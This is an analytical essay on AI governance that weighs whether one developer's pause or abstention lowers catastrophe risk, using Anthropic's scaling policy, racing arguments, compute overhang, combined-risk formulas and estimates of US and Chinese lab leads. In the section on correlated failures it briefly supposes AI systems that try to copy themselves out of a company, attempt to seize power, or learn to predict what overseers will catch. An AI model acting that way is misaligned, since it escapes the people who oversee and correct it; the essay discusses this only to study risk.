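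If Anthropic has or is about to have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it must make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will delay development and deployment until it can make that argument or no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the other situation, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has or is about to have such a model can make a strong safety argument. Anthropic must then be at least as safe as they are, and will delay until it is.

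These promises don't cover a close race against careless rivals, which may be the most dangerous situation. Even when Anthropic is ahead, a two-month lead would commit it to a delay of only about two months. If every leading company adopted the same policy, none would have to stop during a close race between companies with weak safeguards. Anthropic also warns that it will often lack the information to be sure which situation it is in. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thought it was better to break the old commitments openly than silently, but that the new version basically gave up on hard commitments.

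In June 2026 Anthropic also said it expected that it would slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier did the same and everyone could verify it. The means of verifying this don't exist yet. Training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, and a developer that secretly continued could take the lead. Anthropic worried that a slowdown without such checks might simply let "the least cautious actors catch up technologically".

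### How much the delay must achieve

Suppose a careful developer would have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if it built the first dangerous system. It abstains, and a rival with a 30% chance builds the system instead. If the delay doesn't make the rival any safer, abstaining raises the risk from 10% to 30%. If a common rule would have removed the risk entirely, abstaining alone achieves (10 − 30) / (10 − 0), or −200%, of that reduction. To make up for the rival's carelessness, the delay would have to lower the rival's risk from 30% to 10%.

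To break even, the delay must lower the rival's risk from 30% to 10%. If safety research halves that risk every year, this takes about 19 months, and a six-month delay lowers the risk only to about 21%. Six months would be enough only if the risk halved roughly every four months.

The delay doesn't have to lower the rival's risk as much if the rival is only slightly less careful. It has to lower that risk by a third if the risk is 15%, and by 80% if it is 50%.

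This example also assumes that the danger ends once the careful developer succeeds, for instance because its AI might defend everyone against the rival's. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), writes that well-directed AI systems are likely to be among the best defences against carelessly built ones.

But the rival might build its own system anyway, with the same 30% chance of catastrophe. If the two systems would fail for separate reasons and the careful developer's success gave no protection against the rival's system, the total risk would be 1 − 0.9 × 0.7, or 37%. The careful developer could reduce this to 30% by stopping, even if the delay did no good. In that case, carrying on would be safer only if the careful developer's success would remove the danger from the rival more than about 26% of the time.

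### Every developer can think it is the careful one

In practice, the careful developer has to estimate both its own risk and its rival's, and it has an obvious interest in the answer. If its own risk is actually 20%, the delay only has to lower the rival's risk by a third for abstaining to be the better choice. If the two are equally dangerous, any delay that lowers the rival's risk is enough.

Lawfare points out that each lab might believe it is more careful than its competitors and conclude that it should keep going. If five labs all think they are the most careful, at least four are wrong, but all five continue. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), OpenAI argued in June that no single lab should decide the pace of AI progress and that democratic governments must ultimately set the rules.

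A coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety also challenged Anthropic's reputation for care, declaring in November 2026 that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). This doesn't settle whether Anthropic should stay in front, because an unsafe company can still be safer than the one that would replace it. But the comparison has to include how Anthropic's lead affects its rivals.

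Amodei argues that a leading company can make its rivals more careful, a process he calls the "Race to the Top". When job candidates choose Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says other companies become much more interested in the practice after a few candidates do this. He thinks this works better when the company is in the lead, but admits that leading also speeds up the whole field.

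In reply, thezvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* argues that Anthropic's strategy encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as to adopt better safety practices. If those practices are still far from good enough, this is a bad trade, especially since a company can also raise standards from second place. Amodei agrees that a company that isn't leading can do this to some extent. A careful developer that falls to second place would therefore lose only some of its influence over other companies.

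Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. But he thinks the field needs to slow down, and Anthropic has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

### Racing can undermine the safety work

A careful developer may want to stay ahead so that its safety researchers can work with the best models. The critic of pausing goes further, arguing that researchers make progress by testing ideas on real models and correcting what goes wrong, and that a pause would stop them from testing ideas on stronger models. Before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, they had nothing like a general intelligence to study, and in the critic's view they achieved very little.

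The critic wrote when GPT-4 was among the strongest models available, and feared that a pause would leave researchers with no better model to study. Today's models are far more capable, so a pause now would leave much more to study. The objection would still apply if the most serious problems appeared only in even stronger models.

*Against racing to AGI* grants that more capable models can help safety research, either as something to study or by doing some of the research. But if racing makes development twice as fast, researchers have half as long with models at each level of capability, for example six months instead of a year with a model at the frontier.

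Other protections, such as laws and agreements between rival governments, take time however good the models are. A developer that races to stay ahead leaves less time for these, so it may not keep the low risk that justified its lead. If racing raised the careful developer's risk from 10% to 15%, the delay would have to cut the rival's 30% risk by half, rather than two-thirds, to match it.

In the paper's two-country example, a country still does worse by holding back alone. Each country gets 3 points if neither races. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Supporters of racing might give each country 2 points if both race, but the paper lowers this to 1 because of the added dangers. Even with that lower score, a country whose rival races gets 1 point by racing and 0 by holding back.

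The scores describe each country's interests, not the chance of catastrophe, and only their order is supposed to matter. The authors are unsure whether a country should race if it knows its rival will. They also note that the scores don't reflect that extinction might be much worse than a rival's victory. Their argument against racing relies mainly on the possibility that a country can influence what its rival does.

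### Using up the lead too early

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that American labs and policymakers fear that slowing down alone would let China take the lead in AI. Even if China never got ahead, a pause by the United States alone could raise risk by shrinking the American lead, which would leave less time for safety work when AI becomes more dangerous.

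Suppose the United States is 12 months ahead of China in AI. If it waits until AI is close to becoming dangerous, it can stop for up to 12 months to test and fix its systems without falling behind. If it instead pauses for nine months now and China continues at the same speed, only three months of the lead remain. If American developers later find a serious fault that takes six months to fix, they have to choose between fixing it properly and staying ahead.

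One participant in a forum debate considered this the most important argument against an American pause without an agreement. They compared such a pause to nuclear disarmament. They favoured international agreements to cut arsenals, but didn't want NATO to destroy all its weapons while Russia and China kept theirs. They thought small cuts that left enough weapons for deterrence could be a good gesture, and would be a much smaller sacrifice than giving up most of a lead in AI.

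Another participant described three ways an American pause might not make the race tighter. China might gain such a large lead that it could be more careful than anyone had been before. It might pause too, because it no longer needed to hurry. Or it might slow down because it had been copying American models and smuggling in American chips. The participant suggested imagining that China had paused instead, and asking which benefits of that pause would also follow from an American one.

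The first participant thought the first two outcomes were less likely, but saw some truth in the third. Even so, the gap would narrow, and most of the slowdown would come early, when it mattered less. If China moved at half speed during the nine-month pause, for instance, the American lead would shrink from 12 months to seven and a half.

This is an argument for pausing at the right time, and it favours saving the lead only if the leader will use it for safety. The leader would have to recognise the dangerous point before passing it, then stop just when its models were most valuable. Anthropic has promised to delay if it has a highly capable model and a significant lead, which fits this plan, but it hasn't promised to hold back earlier to make the lead last longer.

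Saving a lead is also risky. *Against racing to AGI* argues that AI companies cannot currently stop determined governments from stealing their models. A year's lead could disappear overnight if a rival stole the model and knew how to use and improve it. A pause that begins late can also raise risk, as it did in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*.

### Computing power accumulates during a pause

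As Christiano pointed out, if chip production continued during a pause, developers would have more hardware afterward. They could also have more data, and could immediately train much larger models than before. The unused computing power is called a *compute overhang*, and it could turn several years of gradual progress into a sudden jump.

A jump in capability is more dangerous than the same progress in smaller steps. Normally, researchers can study each generation of models and use systems they already understand to help check the next. After a jump, the new models might differ too much from the old ones for this to work well, and people would have less time to notice and correct mistakes.

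One critic of pausing notes that the computing power a given amount of money could buy doubled about every 2.5 years between 2006 and 2021. If that trend continued, the same money would buy 256 times as much after a twenty-year pause and 16 times as much after ten years, but only about 32% more after one year and 15% more after six months. Developers could also spend more on chips each year, which could make the jump in computing power after a pause larger, but the jump would still be much smaller after a short pause than after a long one.

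Under partial adoption, the overhang of unused computing capacity builds up only at the developers that paused, because unrestricted developers use new chips as they arrive. If the paused developers are small, their return may hardly affect the frontier, but if they own most of the world's computing power, they could catch up quickly and then push the frontier forward suddenly.

Governments could also limit the overhang by restricting chip production, though the critic thinks this would be politically much harder because chips have so many other uses. They could lift the restriction gradually, but the critic doubts they would manage it, because the countries that had paused would face growing pressure to end the restriction all at once as unrestricted countries caught up. Carlsmith's staged arrangement would avoid a sudden release only if developers kept to its stages even when a rival was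 about to overtake them.

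## How danger adds up across developers

Part of the disagreement about partial restriction comes from different estimates of how dangerous each developer is. Two people can agree that each developer that abstains removes its own danger and still disagree about how far the total risk falls.

Suppose that *n* developers carry on without restriction. Over some fixed period, each has a probability *p* of causing a catastrophe, and what happens at one has no bearing on the others. Each avoids catastrophe with probability 1 − *p*, so all of them avoid it with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. That gives:

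total risk = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

Assume for now that an abstaining developer poses no danger at all, and that its decision doesn't change what the others do. With five developers, the total risk looks like this for three values of *p*:

| Developers abstaining | *p* = 2% | *p* = 50% | *p* = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 5 | 9.6% | 96.9% | 99.999% |
| 1 of 5 | 7.8% | 93.8% | 99.99% |
| 2 of 5 | 5.9% | 87.5% | 99.9% |
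| 3 of 5 | 4.0% | 75% | 99% |
| 4 of 5 | 2% | 50% | 90% |
| 5 of 5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

If five developers each have an independent 2% chance of causing a disaster, one abstention removes about a fifth of the total risk and four remove 79%, so risk falls almost in proportion to the number of developers that abstain. If each developer's chance is 50%, one abstention removes only 3.1 percentage points and four remove 46.9, a little under half of what all five would remove. At 90%, one abstention removes less than 0.01 points, and four still leave a 90% risk. The effect is then very close to all-or-nothing, even though the developers' risks are independent.

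### Saturation

One developer's abstention changes the outcome only if that developer would have caused a catastrophe and none of the others would. The probability of this is *p*(1 − *p*)^(*n* − 1). When *p* is 2%, there is a 92% chance that the other four are all safe, so abstaining lowers the total risk by nearly the full 2 percentage points. That chance falls to 1 in 16 when *p* is 50%, and to 1 in 10,000 when *p* is 90%. The total risk is then so close to certainty that one developer's abstention hardly lowers it, which is what *saturation* means.

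If Carlsmith's 2022 lower bound of 10% came entirely from five developers who each posed an equal and separate danger, each would have about a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe. Yudkowsky's estimates are at the high end of the table. The two could accept the same formula and still give opposite advice about whether a single company should pause.

Saturation appears only when we measure risk as a probability. If we measure it as cumulative hazard, each of five equal developers always contributes a fifth. At *p* = 50%, each adds 0.69 of hazard, for a total of 3.47, and one abstention removes 0.69. The probability of catastrophe, 1 − e^(−H), barely falls because it flattens out as the total hazard H grows. Still, if catastrophe is equally likely at every moment, the average wait for one gets a quarter longer when one developer in five stops.

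With five developers, one abstention reduces the total risk most when *p* is 20%, lowering it from 67.2% to 59.0%. Above that point, the reduction shrinks as *p* rises. Someone who raises their estimate of *p* from 20% to 50% should be more worried but expect less from one company's restraint. If better safety methods cut every developer's risk from 50% to 25%, one abstention would remove 7.9 percentage points instead of 3.1. Better safety methods and partial restriction can therefore make each other more valuable.

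The same is true of one abstention and the next. At *p* = 50%, the five abstentions remove 3.1, 6.3, 12.5, 25 and 50 points in turn, each twice as much as the one before. This pattern also appears in what economists call interdependent security, which Howard Kunreuther and Geoffrey Heal first modelled in 2003. *Interdependent Defense Games* (2012) describes airline baggage as a standard example. An airline can screen its own passengers' bags, but a bomb may still arrive in a bag transferred from an airline that doesn't, so screening is worth more when other airlines do it too. *Cooperative Security Against Interdependent Risks* (2022) notes that Heal and Kunreuther later studied when such a group can tip from a bad equilibrium to a good one. In principle, developers could tip in the same way, with each abstention giving the next developer a stronger reason to stop. But this works only if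 they care more about the risk they remove than about what they give up.

### When developers fail for the same reason

The formula assumes that developers fail independently, and there are good reasons to doubt this. *Safety Cases* (2024), a paper on how developers could justify claims that their AI is safe, applies the same formula to the parts of one developer's AI and calls it a "naive model". If a developer catches one system trying to copy itself out of the company, it will probably watch similar systems more closely, making later attempts less likely to succeed. The risk then depends on whether an attempt succeeds before the developer catches one.

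Suppose that as long as any developer continues, some AI system will eventually try to seize power. The first attempt has a 50% chance of success, and a failed attempt alerts everyone in time to prevent another. The total risk is then 50% with either five developers or one, so four of the five could abstain without lowering it. If each developer instead posed an independent 50% risk, the total risk would be 96.9% with five developers and 50% with one.

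This example is optimistic about warnings. Carlsmith expects early failures to help, but not necessarily enough. Developers might train a system out of the behaviour they noticed without fixing the objective behind it, and more capable systems would be better at predicting what people would catch. Some developers might also carry on because they think the risk is lower or are willing to accept more of it. The less warnings help, the more separate each developer's danger is from the others'.

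More importantly, the developers' risks can all depend on a shared fact about the technology, such as alignment being too hard for any of them to solve. In that case, as in the four-premise argument for all-or-nothing, the risk stays the same until the last developer abstains.

Most people probably believe in a mixture of shared and separate dangers. Suppose there is a 10% chance that alignment is too hard for everyone, in which case any developer who proceeds causes a catastrophe. Otherwise, each developer has a separate 2% chance of causing one. With five developers, the total risk is 18.6%. One abstention lowers it to 17.0%. Four lower it to 11.8%, which achieves 37% of the reduction that five abstentions would. Without the shared danger, four abstentions would achieve 79%.

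In this mixture, a developer acting alone would carry a risk of 11.8%. If five developers each had that risk but failed independently, the total risk would be 46.6%, and four of them abstaining would achieve 75% of the reduction from all five abstaining. Compared with independent failures, a shared cause makes the total risk lower and partial restriction less effective. Knowing exactly how dangerous one developer is therefore wouldn't tell us how much its restraint would reduce the total risk.

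It is unclear how much AI developers' failures have in common. *Homogeneity vs. heterogeneity in AI takeoff scenarios* argues that if the advanced AI systems in use are similar, whether the first is aligned will largely determine whether later ones are. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) reports a related worry that AI agents built from the same components could share weaknesses. Its review of work linking AI safety and AI ethics found only six papers on the collective safety of many systems. One reader of the homogeneity argument doubted that everyone who adapted an aligned system would be careful enough to keep it aligned, and guessed that developers would use similar learning methods but end up with different trained models.

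Carlsmith takes a middle position. He counts the difficulty of alignment as one source of correlation between developers' risks, but thinks that if safety also requires some caution, more developers mean a higher chance that one of them fails. He suggests an analogy with the winner's curse, in which the winner of an auction is often the bidder who most overestimated the prize's value. Similarly, the developer that releases a dangerous system may be the one that most overestimated its safety.

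Suppose that five developers have all built the same unsafe system, and that each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly concluding that it is safe and releasing it. The chance that at least one releases it is 41%. If one developer abstains, this falls to 34%. Abstention helps even though the systems share the same flaw, because the developers' mistakes in judgment are independent. If all five relied on the same faulty test, they would probably make the same mistake, and abstention would do little unless all five abstained.

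Partial restriction can also reduce risk more than proportionally. Carlsmith points out that many uncoordinated systems could together cause a catastrophe that none of them would cause alone. Suppose a catastrophe requires failures at three or more of five developers, each of which has an independent 50% chance of failing. The total risk is 50%. If one developer abstains, the risk falls to 31%. If two abstain, it falls to 12.5%, and if three abstain, it falls to zero. Abstention by two of the five would therefore remove 75% of the risk. This assumes the remaining developers don't take over the abstaining developers' customers. If they do, fewer companies might cause just as much harm.

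### When some developers are more dangerous than others

Suppose failures are separate again, but one developer is reckless, with a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe, and the other four are careful, with a 5% chance each. The total risk is 1 − 0.5 × 0.95^4, or 59.3%. If the reckless developer abstains, the risk falls to 18.5%. If one careful developer abstains, it falls only to 57.1%. If all four careful developers abstain, it is still 50%.

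If only the reckless developer abstains, this achieves 69% of the gain from all five abstaining. The four careful developers make up 80% of the group, but they achieve 16% of that gain if only they abstain.

If one of the five developers, chosen at random and possibly the reckless one, abstained, this would remove 9.9 points on average. That is about 17% of the full gain, close to the proportional 20%. But abstention is unlikely to be random, because a company that takes the danger seriously is more likely both to restrict itself and to have been relatively safe already. Estimates based on the average developer will therefore overstate the benefit of voluntary restraint.

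Besides differing in how well they understand the danger, some developers may gain more from a particular kind of AI, care more about profit or power than about harm to everyone else, or face weaker laws and less liability. Carlsmith adds that developers that spend less on alignment may increase their systems' capabilities faster, which could leave the most powerful systems with the least cautious companies. He also notes that responsible developers may have more resources and talent, which would tend to have the opposite effect.

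A law that binds the reckless developer could therefore reduce risk far more than promises from the other four. It would still leave a risk of 18.5% in this example, nearly all of which would go away only if the careful developers stopped too.

### Sum, weakest link and best effort

Economists have studied similar differences in how people provide public goods. A public good benefits everyone, including people who didn't contribute to it, and one person's benefit doesn't leave less for others. A low risk of AI catastrophe is a public good in this sense. Economists traditionally assumed that the amount of a public good was the sum of everyone's contributions. Jack Hirshleifer's *From weakest-link to best-shot* (1983) described two alternatives. In one, the amount depends on the smallest contribution, and in the other, it depends on the largest.

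Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* illustrates all three with a city's defences. The city's safety might depend on the combined work of everyone who helps build a wall, on the height of the wall at its lowest point, or, if there are several walls, on the height of the highest one. Scott Barrett's *Why Cooperate?* (2007) applies the same distinctions to global problems such as climate change, polio and asteroids.

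**The sum of efforts** corresponds to the proportional view. Barrett's example, in a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), is greenhouse gas emissions, where cutting a tonne helps equally anywhere. AI fits this category if developers are about equally dangerous, their failures are separate, and the total risk is low enough to avoid saturation. Barrett also warns that when some countries cut emissions, polluting industry may move to others. If one developer in five abstained at *p* = 2%, and half of its hazard moved to its rivals in the same way, its abstention would achieve only about 10% of the full gain.

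**The weakest link** corresponds to the all-or-nothing view. Barrett's clearest example is disease eradication, because a disease remains a threat to everyone if even one country fails to eliminate it. AI fits this model if any unrestricted developer would almost certainly cause a catastrophe, or if all unrestricted developers would fail for the same reason. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025), in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, apply the model more broadly, on the grounds that unsafe AI development anywhere could endanger people everywhere. But that is true even when *p* is 2%, and in that case the risk would still fall by most of its original amount if four of five developers abstained. The all-or-nothing view holds only if one remaining developer would leave the risk almost as high as before.

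Partial efforts can help even when the full goal requires every country to succeed. Eradicating a disease lets every country stop vaccinating, but controlling it saves lives long before then. Rich countries had already eliminated smallpox within their borders when the global eradication effort began. The comparison is less encouraging for AI, because restricting its own companies doesn't protect a country from a misaligned superintelligence built elsewhere, but partial restriction could still prevent smaller disasters.

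**The single best effort** matches the view that a careful leader should stay in front. Barrett's examples include the polio vaccines, which American researchers developed and people used around the world. AI fits this case if one developer's success could protect everyone, either by producing a safety method others can use or by building an AI that can defend against dangerous ones.

The combined-risk formula works for this kind of success too. Suppose a careful leader has a 50% chance of finding such a method and four other developers have a 5% chance each. The chance that somebody finds it is 59.3% with the leader and 18.5% without. These figures match the example of the reckless developer, but here the developer that matters most is the one that should continue. If all five had a 50% chance each, one developer stopping would reduce the chance of success only from 96.9% to 93.8%.

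Even then, the leader may not need to keep building more capable systems. Blomquist and colleagues suggest best-effort advances might include formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to check how a system behaves. A company could keep working on this after capping its systems' capabilities. The case for staying in front is stronger for methods that researchers can discover only with the most capable systems. Blomquist and colleagues think some safety work is tied to capabilities in this way. But other developers would also have to use the method, and if it slows them down, the most reckless may refuse, so safety would again depend on the weakest link.

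These categories don't cover every case. Cornes (2007) treats Hirshleifer's weakest link and best shot as extremes, with "weaker link" and "better shot" cases in between. The mixture of a shared 10% danger and separate 2% dangers is one such case for AI. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) states that coalitions are usually the best way to address AI risks, because the risks are global. How much a coalition achieves if one developer stays out still depends on the category, since a danger can be global in all three.

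### Who has a reason to contribute

Hirshleifer predicted that people would contribute closest to the ideal amount when the weakest contribution decides the result, and fall furthest short when the best one does. In the weakest-link case, anyone who contributes less than the others lowers the result for everyone, including themselves, whereas in the best-effort case people can wait for someone else to do the work. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) reports strong experimental support for these predictions.

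On the all-or-nothing view, once every other developer has stopped, the last one knows that its decision matters enormously, but that may not be enough to make it stop too. Barrett's analysis of disease eradication shows why. If the last country benefits from eliminating the disease once everyone else has, the countries only need to coordinate. If it would still rather not pay for elimination, they need some way to enforce an agreement. The last AI developer might also prefer not to stop, because it might have the whole market for advanced AI to itself and might not believe that its own system is dangerous.

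In Varian's model, the weakest link is the participant who benefits least from reliability relative to its cost. For AI, that could be a developer that thinks catastrophe is unlikely or one that would lose a lot of money by stopping. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts' judgments, describes the underlying problem as one of collective action. A developer that slows down for safety bears the competitive disadvantage itself, while society as a whole benefits.

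Barrett also devotes a chapter to mutual restraint, in which states agree on what they ought not to do. A capability restriction is closer to this than to building a wall or developing a vaccine. Protecting the ozone layer involved both a sum of efforts and mutual restraint. Every country's emissions of ozone-destroying chemicals added to the damage, so every cut helped, but each country could still prefer that the others banned the chemicals while it kept using some. The Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased them out, dealt with this by restricting trade with countries that stayed out and compensating developing countries for the cost of complying.

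## Leading developers, lagging developers and coalitions

A restriction can cover most AI developers and still not delay the first dangerous system. Suppose five developers are on course to reach some dangerous capability 12, 14, 15, 19 and 26 months from now. Assume that developers who adopt the restriction never reach it and, for now, that the others keep to their schedules. The delay then depends only on when the first of the remaining developers gets there.

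| Who abstains | Number abstaining | First arrival | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 of 5 | month 12 | none |
| The leader | 1 of 5 | month 14 | 2 months |
| The top two | 2 of 5 | month 15 | 3 months |
| The top three | 3 of 5 | month 19 | 7 months |
| All but the last | 4 of 5 | month 26 | 14 months |
| All but the leader | 4 of 5 | month 12 | none |

Four developers abstain in each of the last two rows, but this gains 14 months in one and nothing in the other. The time gained from one developer's abstention also depends on whether the developers ahead of it abstain. The third developer gains no time by abstaining alone, but adds four months if the first two have already abstained.

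The real field is lopsided too. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts three American companies at the frontier with a changing group of dozens in China. The share of developers abstaining would be small if only the three American companies abstained, and large if all the Chinese developers abstained and the Americans carried on. In the second case, the first dangerous system would probably arrive just as soon as if no one had abstained.

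The followers may fall behind schedule without the leader's work if they have been relying on it. If they all took 10% longer once the leader abstained, the second developer would arrive after 15.4 months, and the leader's abstention would gain 3.4 months instead of 2. If they took 36% longer, the leader's abstention alone would gain seven months, as much as the table shows for abstention by the top three.

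### What followers can contribute

Now suppose the second and third developers abstain and the leader continues. The leader still finishes in month 12, but its lead grows from two months to seven because its nearest rival is now the developer due in month 19. It could stop for more than six months to test and repair its system and still finish first.

When only lagging developers adopt restrictions, this helps only if the leader uses its extra lead for safety work. Anthropic has promised to delay when it has a significant lead, which would use some of it, but a leader without such a policy could just benefit from having less competition.

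Amodei applies the same reasoning to countries. He thinks democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead China, so he wants the largest possible lead. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian reports that she asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. She worries that "get ahead first" will become a permanent argument against slowing down. If she is right, followers could hold back for years without the leader ever using its lead to slow down.

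Lagging developers' models can also be dangerous. In a controlled test by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, the Chinese model GLM 5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, the model derived the attacks from security patches that hadn't yet reached users. GLM 5.3 is an open-weight model, so anyone can download its trained parameters and run it. If a lagging developer agreed to keep such a model to itself, that wouldn't slow the leading developers, but it would keep the capability from many people who could never have built it.

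### How large the leads are

GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, for about a year, far longer than any later model. The lead changed 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, and the median time in the lead was about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*.

That count is of models, and a company often breaks its own record. The website Globaia counts 12 times that the record on the same index passed from one company to another, up to November 2026, when Anthropic set a record of 174. Since GPT-4 lost the record, a company has kept it for a little under three months on average.

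Epoch AI's scores for models released by 20 April 2026 show how close the leading companies can be. OpenAI's best model scored 157.7, Google DeepMind's 156.6, Anthropic's 156.2 and Meta's 155.1. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 151.6. The highest score has risen by about 14 points a year since GPT-4, so Meta was roughly two months behind OpenAI and Moonshot was about five months behind.

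If OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all stopped that day and Meta had continued at its usual pace, Meta would have caught up with them in about two months. If Meta had stopped too, Moonshot would have caught up in about five months, assuming no other company was closer. These figures are rough because the uncertainty in each score is larger than the gaps between the American companies. They also leave out unreleased models, such as Claude Mythos Preview.

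Leads also change quickly. In October 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra were tied for first, with Google's Gemini 4 Argon just behind at 166 (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*), so neither Anthropic nor OpenAI could have gained much time by stopping alone. By 11 November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had set the record of 174, eight points above Google's best. That lead equals nearly seven months of progress at the average pace.

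The open-weight lag measures how soon a capability reaches everyone. Between January and late May 2026, the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the frontier, compared with three months from 2023 to October 2025. For each day, Epoch AI takes the best open-weight model and finds the most recent date on which no model was significantly better. The lag grows to six months if the open-weight model has to score strictly higher than the old leader, rather than just not be significantly worse. The true gap may be larger, since open-weight models tend to do worse on tests with private questions.

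The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, estimated in July 2026 that two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, did about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. NDTV reports that the gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. The institute tested only cyber tasks. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested DeepSeek V4-Pro on a wider range of abilities in April and put it about eight months behind, according to Inc. Russia. In October, Mantell and Stewart estimated that the best open-weight model lagged by six to seven months on cybersecurity. Since the tests differ, these figures don't show whether the gap grew between July and October.

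The best single estimate of how far the leading Chinese developers lag behind the leading American ones is probably six and a half months. It comes from 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, which compares China's best models with older American ones across dozens of tests. It is close to Epoch AI's stricter estimate of six months, as expected, since most of the best open-weight models are Chinese.

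Some headlines suggest a much smaller gap. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reported that in October Bloomberg Intelligence put Chinese models just 3% behind on benchmark scores, down from 15% earlier in the year. That figure compares DeepSeek's new model (81.1) with Anthropic's best (83.4) on a single benchmark, LiveBench. About a month later, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* reported scores of 47 for the best Chinese model and 65 for Claude Fable 5.2 on another index, a gap of 28%. Neither percentage converts directly into time, because a two-point gap could take weeks to close on one test and many months on another.

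In the five-developer example, the delay from a pause depends on how long the follower will need to reach the leader's present level. The usual lag figures, even those in months, instead measure how long ago the leader had the capability the follower has now. scaling01 distinguishes these forward-looking and backward-looking gaps in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* The forward-looking gap is a forecast that depends on the follower's chips and staff and on how much its own AI speeds up its research. The two gaps are equal only if the follower takes as long to make the same progress as the leader did.

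### How capability spreads

Lagging developers catch up faster when they can learn from others' work, and the oldest way to do that is to read published research. Google's researchers published the transformer, and OpenAI and Anthropic built their businesses on it. A commenter on AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a plan for slowing AI development, gives this example and argues that most progress in AI has come from researchers giving away their ideas. A developer that abstains can stop publishing, but it can't withdraw research that is already public.

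Releasing a model's weights spreads capabilities even more than publishing a paper does, because a rival can download a working model and start building on it the same day, without first having to make an idea work. According to 80,000 Hours, most of China's AI companies release the weights of their best models. A pause by American companies that keep their weights private would not stop rivals from building on those models.

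A follower can also learn from a model whose weights are private, through distillation. The follower sends the stronger model millions of questions, records the answers and, where it can, the reasoning, and trains its own model to imitate them. Anthropic has accused several Chinese developers of doing this and says that Alibaba alone exchanged more than 151 million messages with Claude in three months. Moonshot has denied that distillation explains the performance of its Kimi K3 model and credits changes to the model's design.

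Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, so independent evidence is useful. Reuters journalists reviewed more than 300 Chinese research papers, patents, company documents and job advertisements and concluded that Chinese developers do train models on answers from ChatGPT and other American systems, according to GSMinfo's *Обмеження США та захист OpenAI і Anthropic загальмували розробку ШІ-моделей у Китаї*. This supports the claim that the practice is common, but not any particular estimate of how much it helps.

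Knowledge also spreads when researchers move. The chief executive of Moonshot and Tencent's chief AI scientist both returned to China from the United States. Qian thinks such cases get more attention than they deserve. Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one in 2025. Chinese developers pay about an eighth as much as American developers and have fewer chips for experiments. She doubts that staff moves would make much difference during a slowdown.

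But that evidence comes from a period when American companies were racing. Researchers stay partly because they can work at the frontier with plenty of computing power. If their employer capped its models, some might leave for a company that hadn't, though nobody knows how many. The nearest such company might well be American.

### Whether followers would slow down without a leader to copy

The best evidence that followers depend on leaders comes from late 2026, when American companies got better at blocking distillation. According to *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report in The Business Times, the new safeguards slowed two Chinese developers, Z.AI and Moonshot. Z.AI had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November and missed the date partly because of the safeguards. These claims come from unnamed people familiar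 with the companies.

Part of the expected delay also comes from a US rule that, since 19 November, has restricted Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips in data centres abroad. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses that access entirely. Z.AI's model may slip into 2027 for the same reason. The report doesn't separate the two causes well enough to show how much delay the distillation safeguards would cause by themselves.

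As it became harder to get training data from Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, Moonshot began distilling Google's and Meta's instead, according to one of the sources. A leading developer that cuts off its rivals may therefore slow them very little if they can distill another leader's model that is nearly as good. The 10% slowdown in the five-developer example is more plausible if the top few developers act together than if only the top one acts.

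A second piece of evidence is that Chinese models are better than China's computing power would predict. The United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power as China, and researchers estimate that this difference alone should put China about 13 months behind, twice the actual lag. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that distillation closes roughly half the gap between American and Chinese models, as if Chinese companies had four times as many chips. Factors other than distillation could explain part of China's smaller lag. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) considers talent alongside distillation as a way for companies with little computing power to compete, and DeepSeek is well known for getting more out of fewer chips.

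If the Institute for Progress is right, Chinese developers would fall further behind if American companies kept improving their models and nobody could copy them. During a pause, however, followers could keep learning from the leader's best model until they had nearly caught up, as long as the company kept selling access to it. After that, they would have no better model to learn from. So the lead might disappear about as fast as before, and most of the followers' slowdown would come afterwards.

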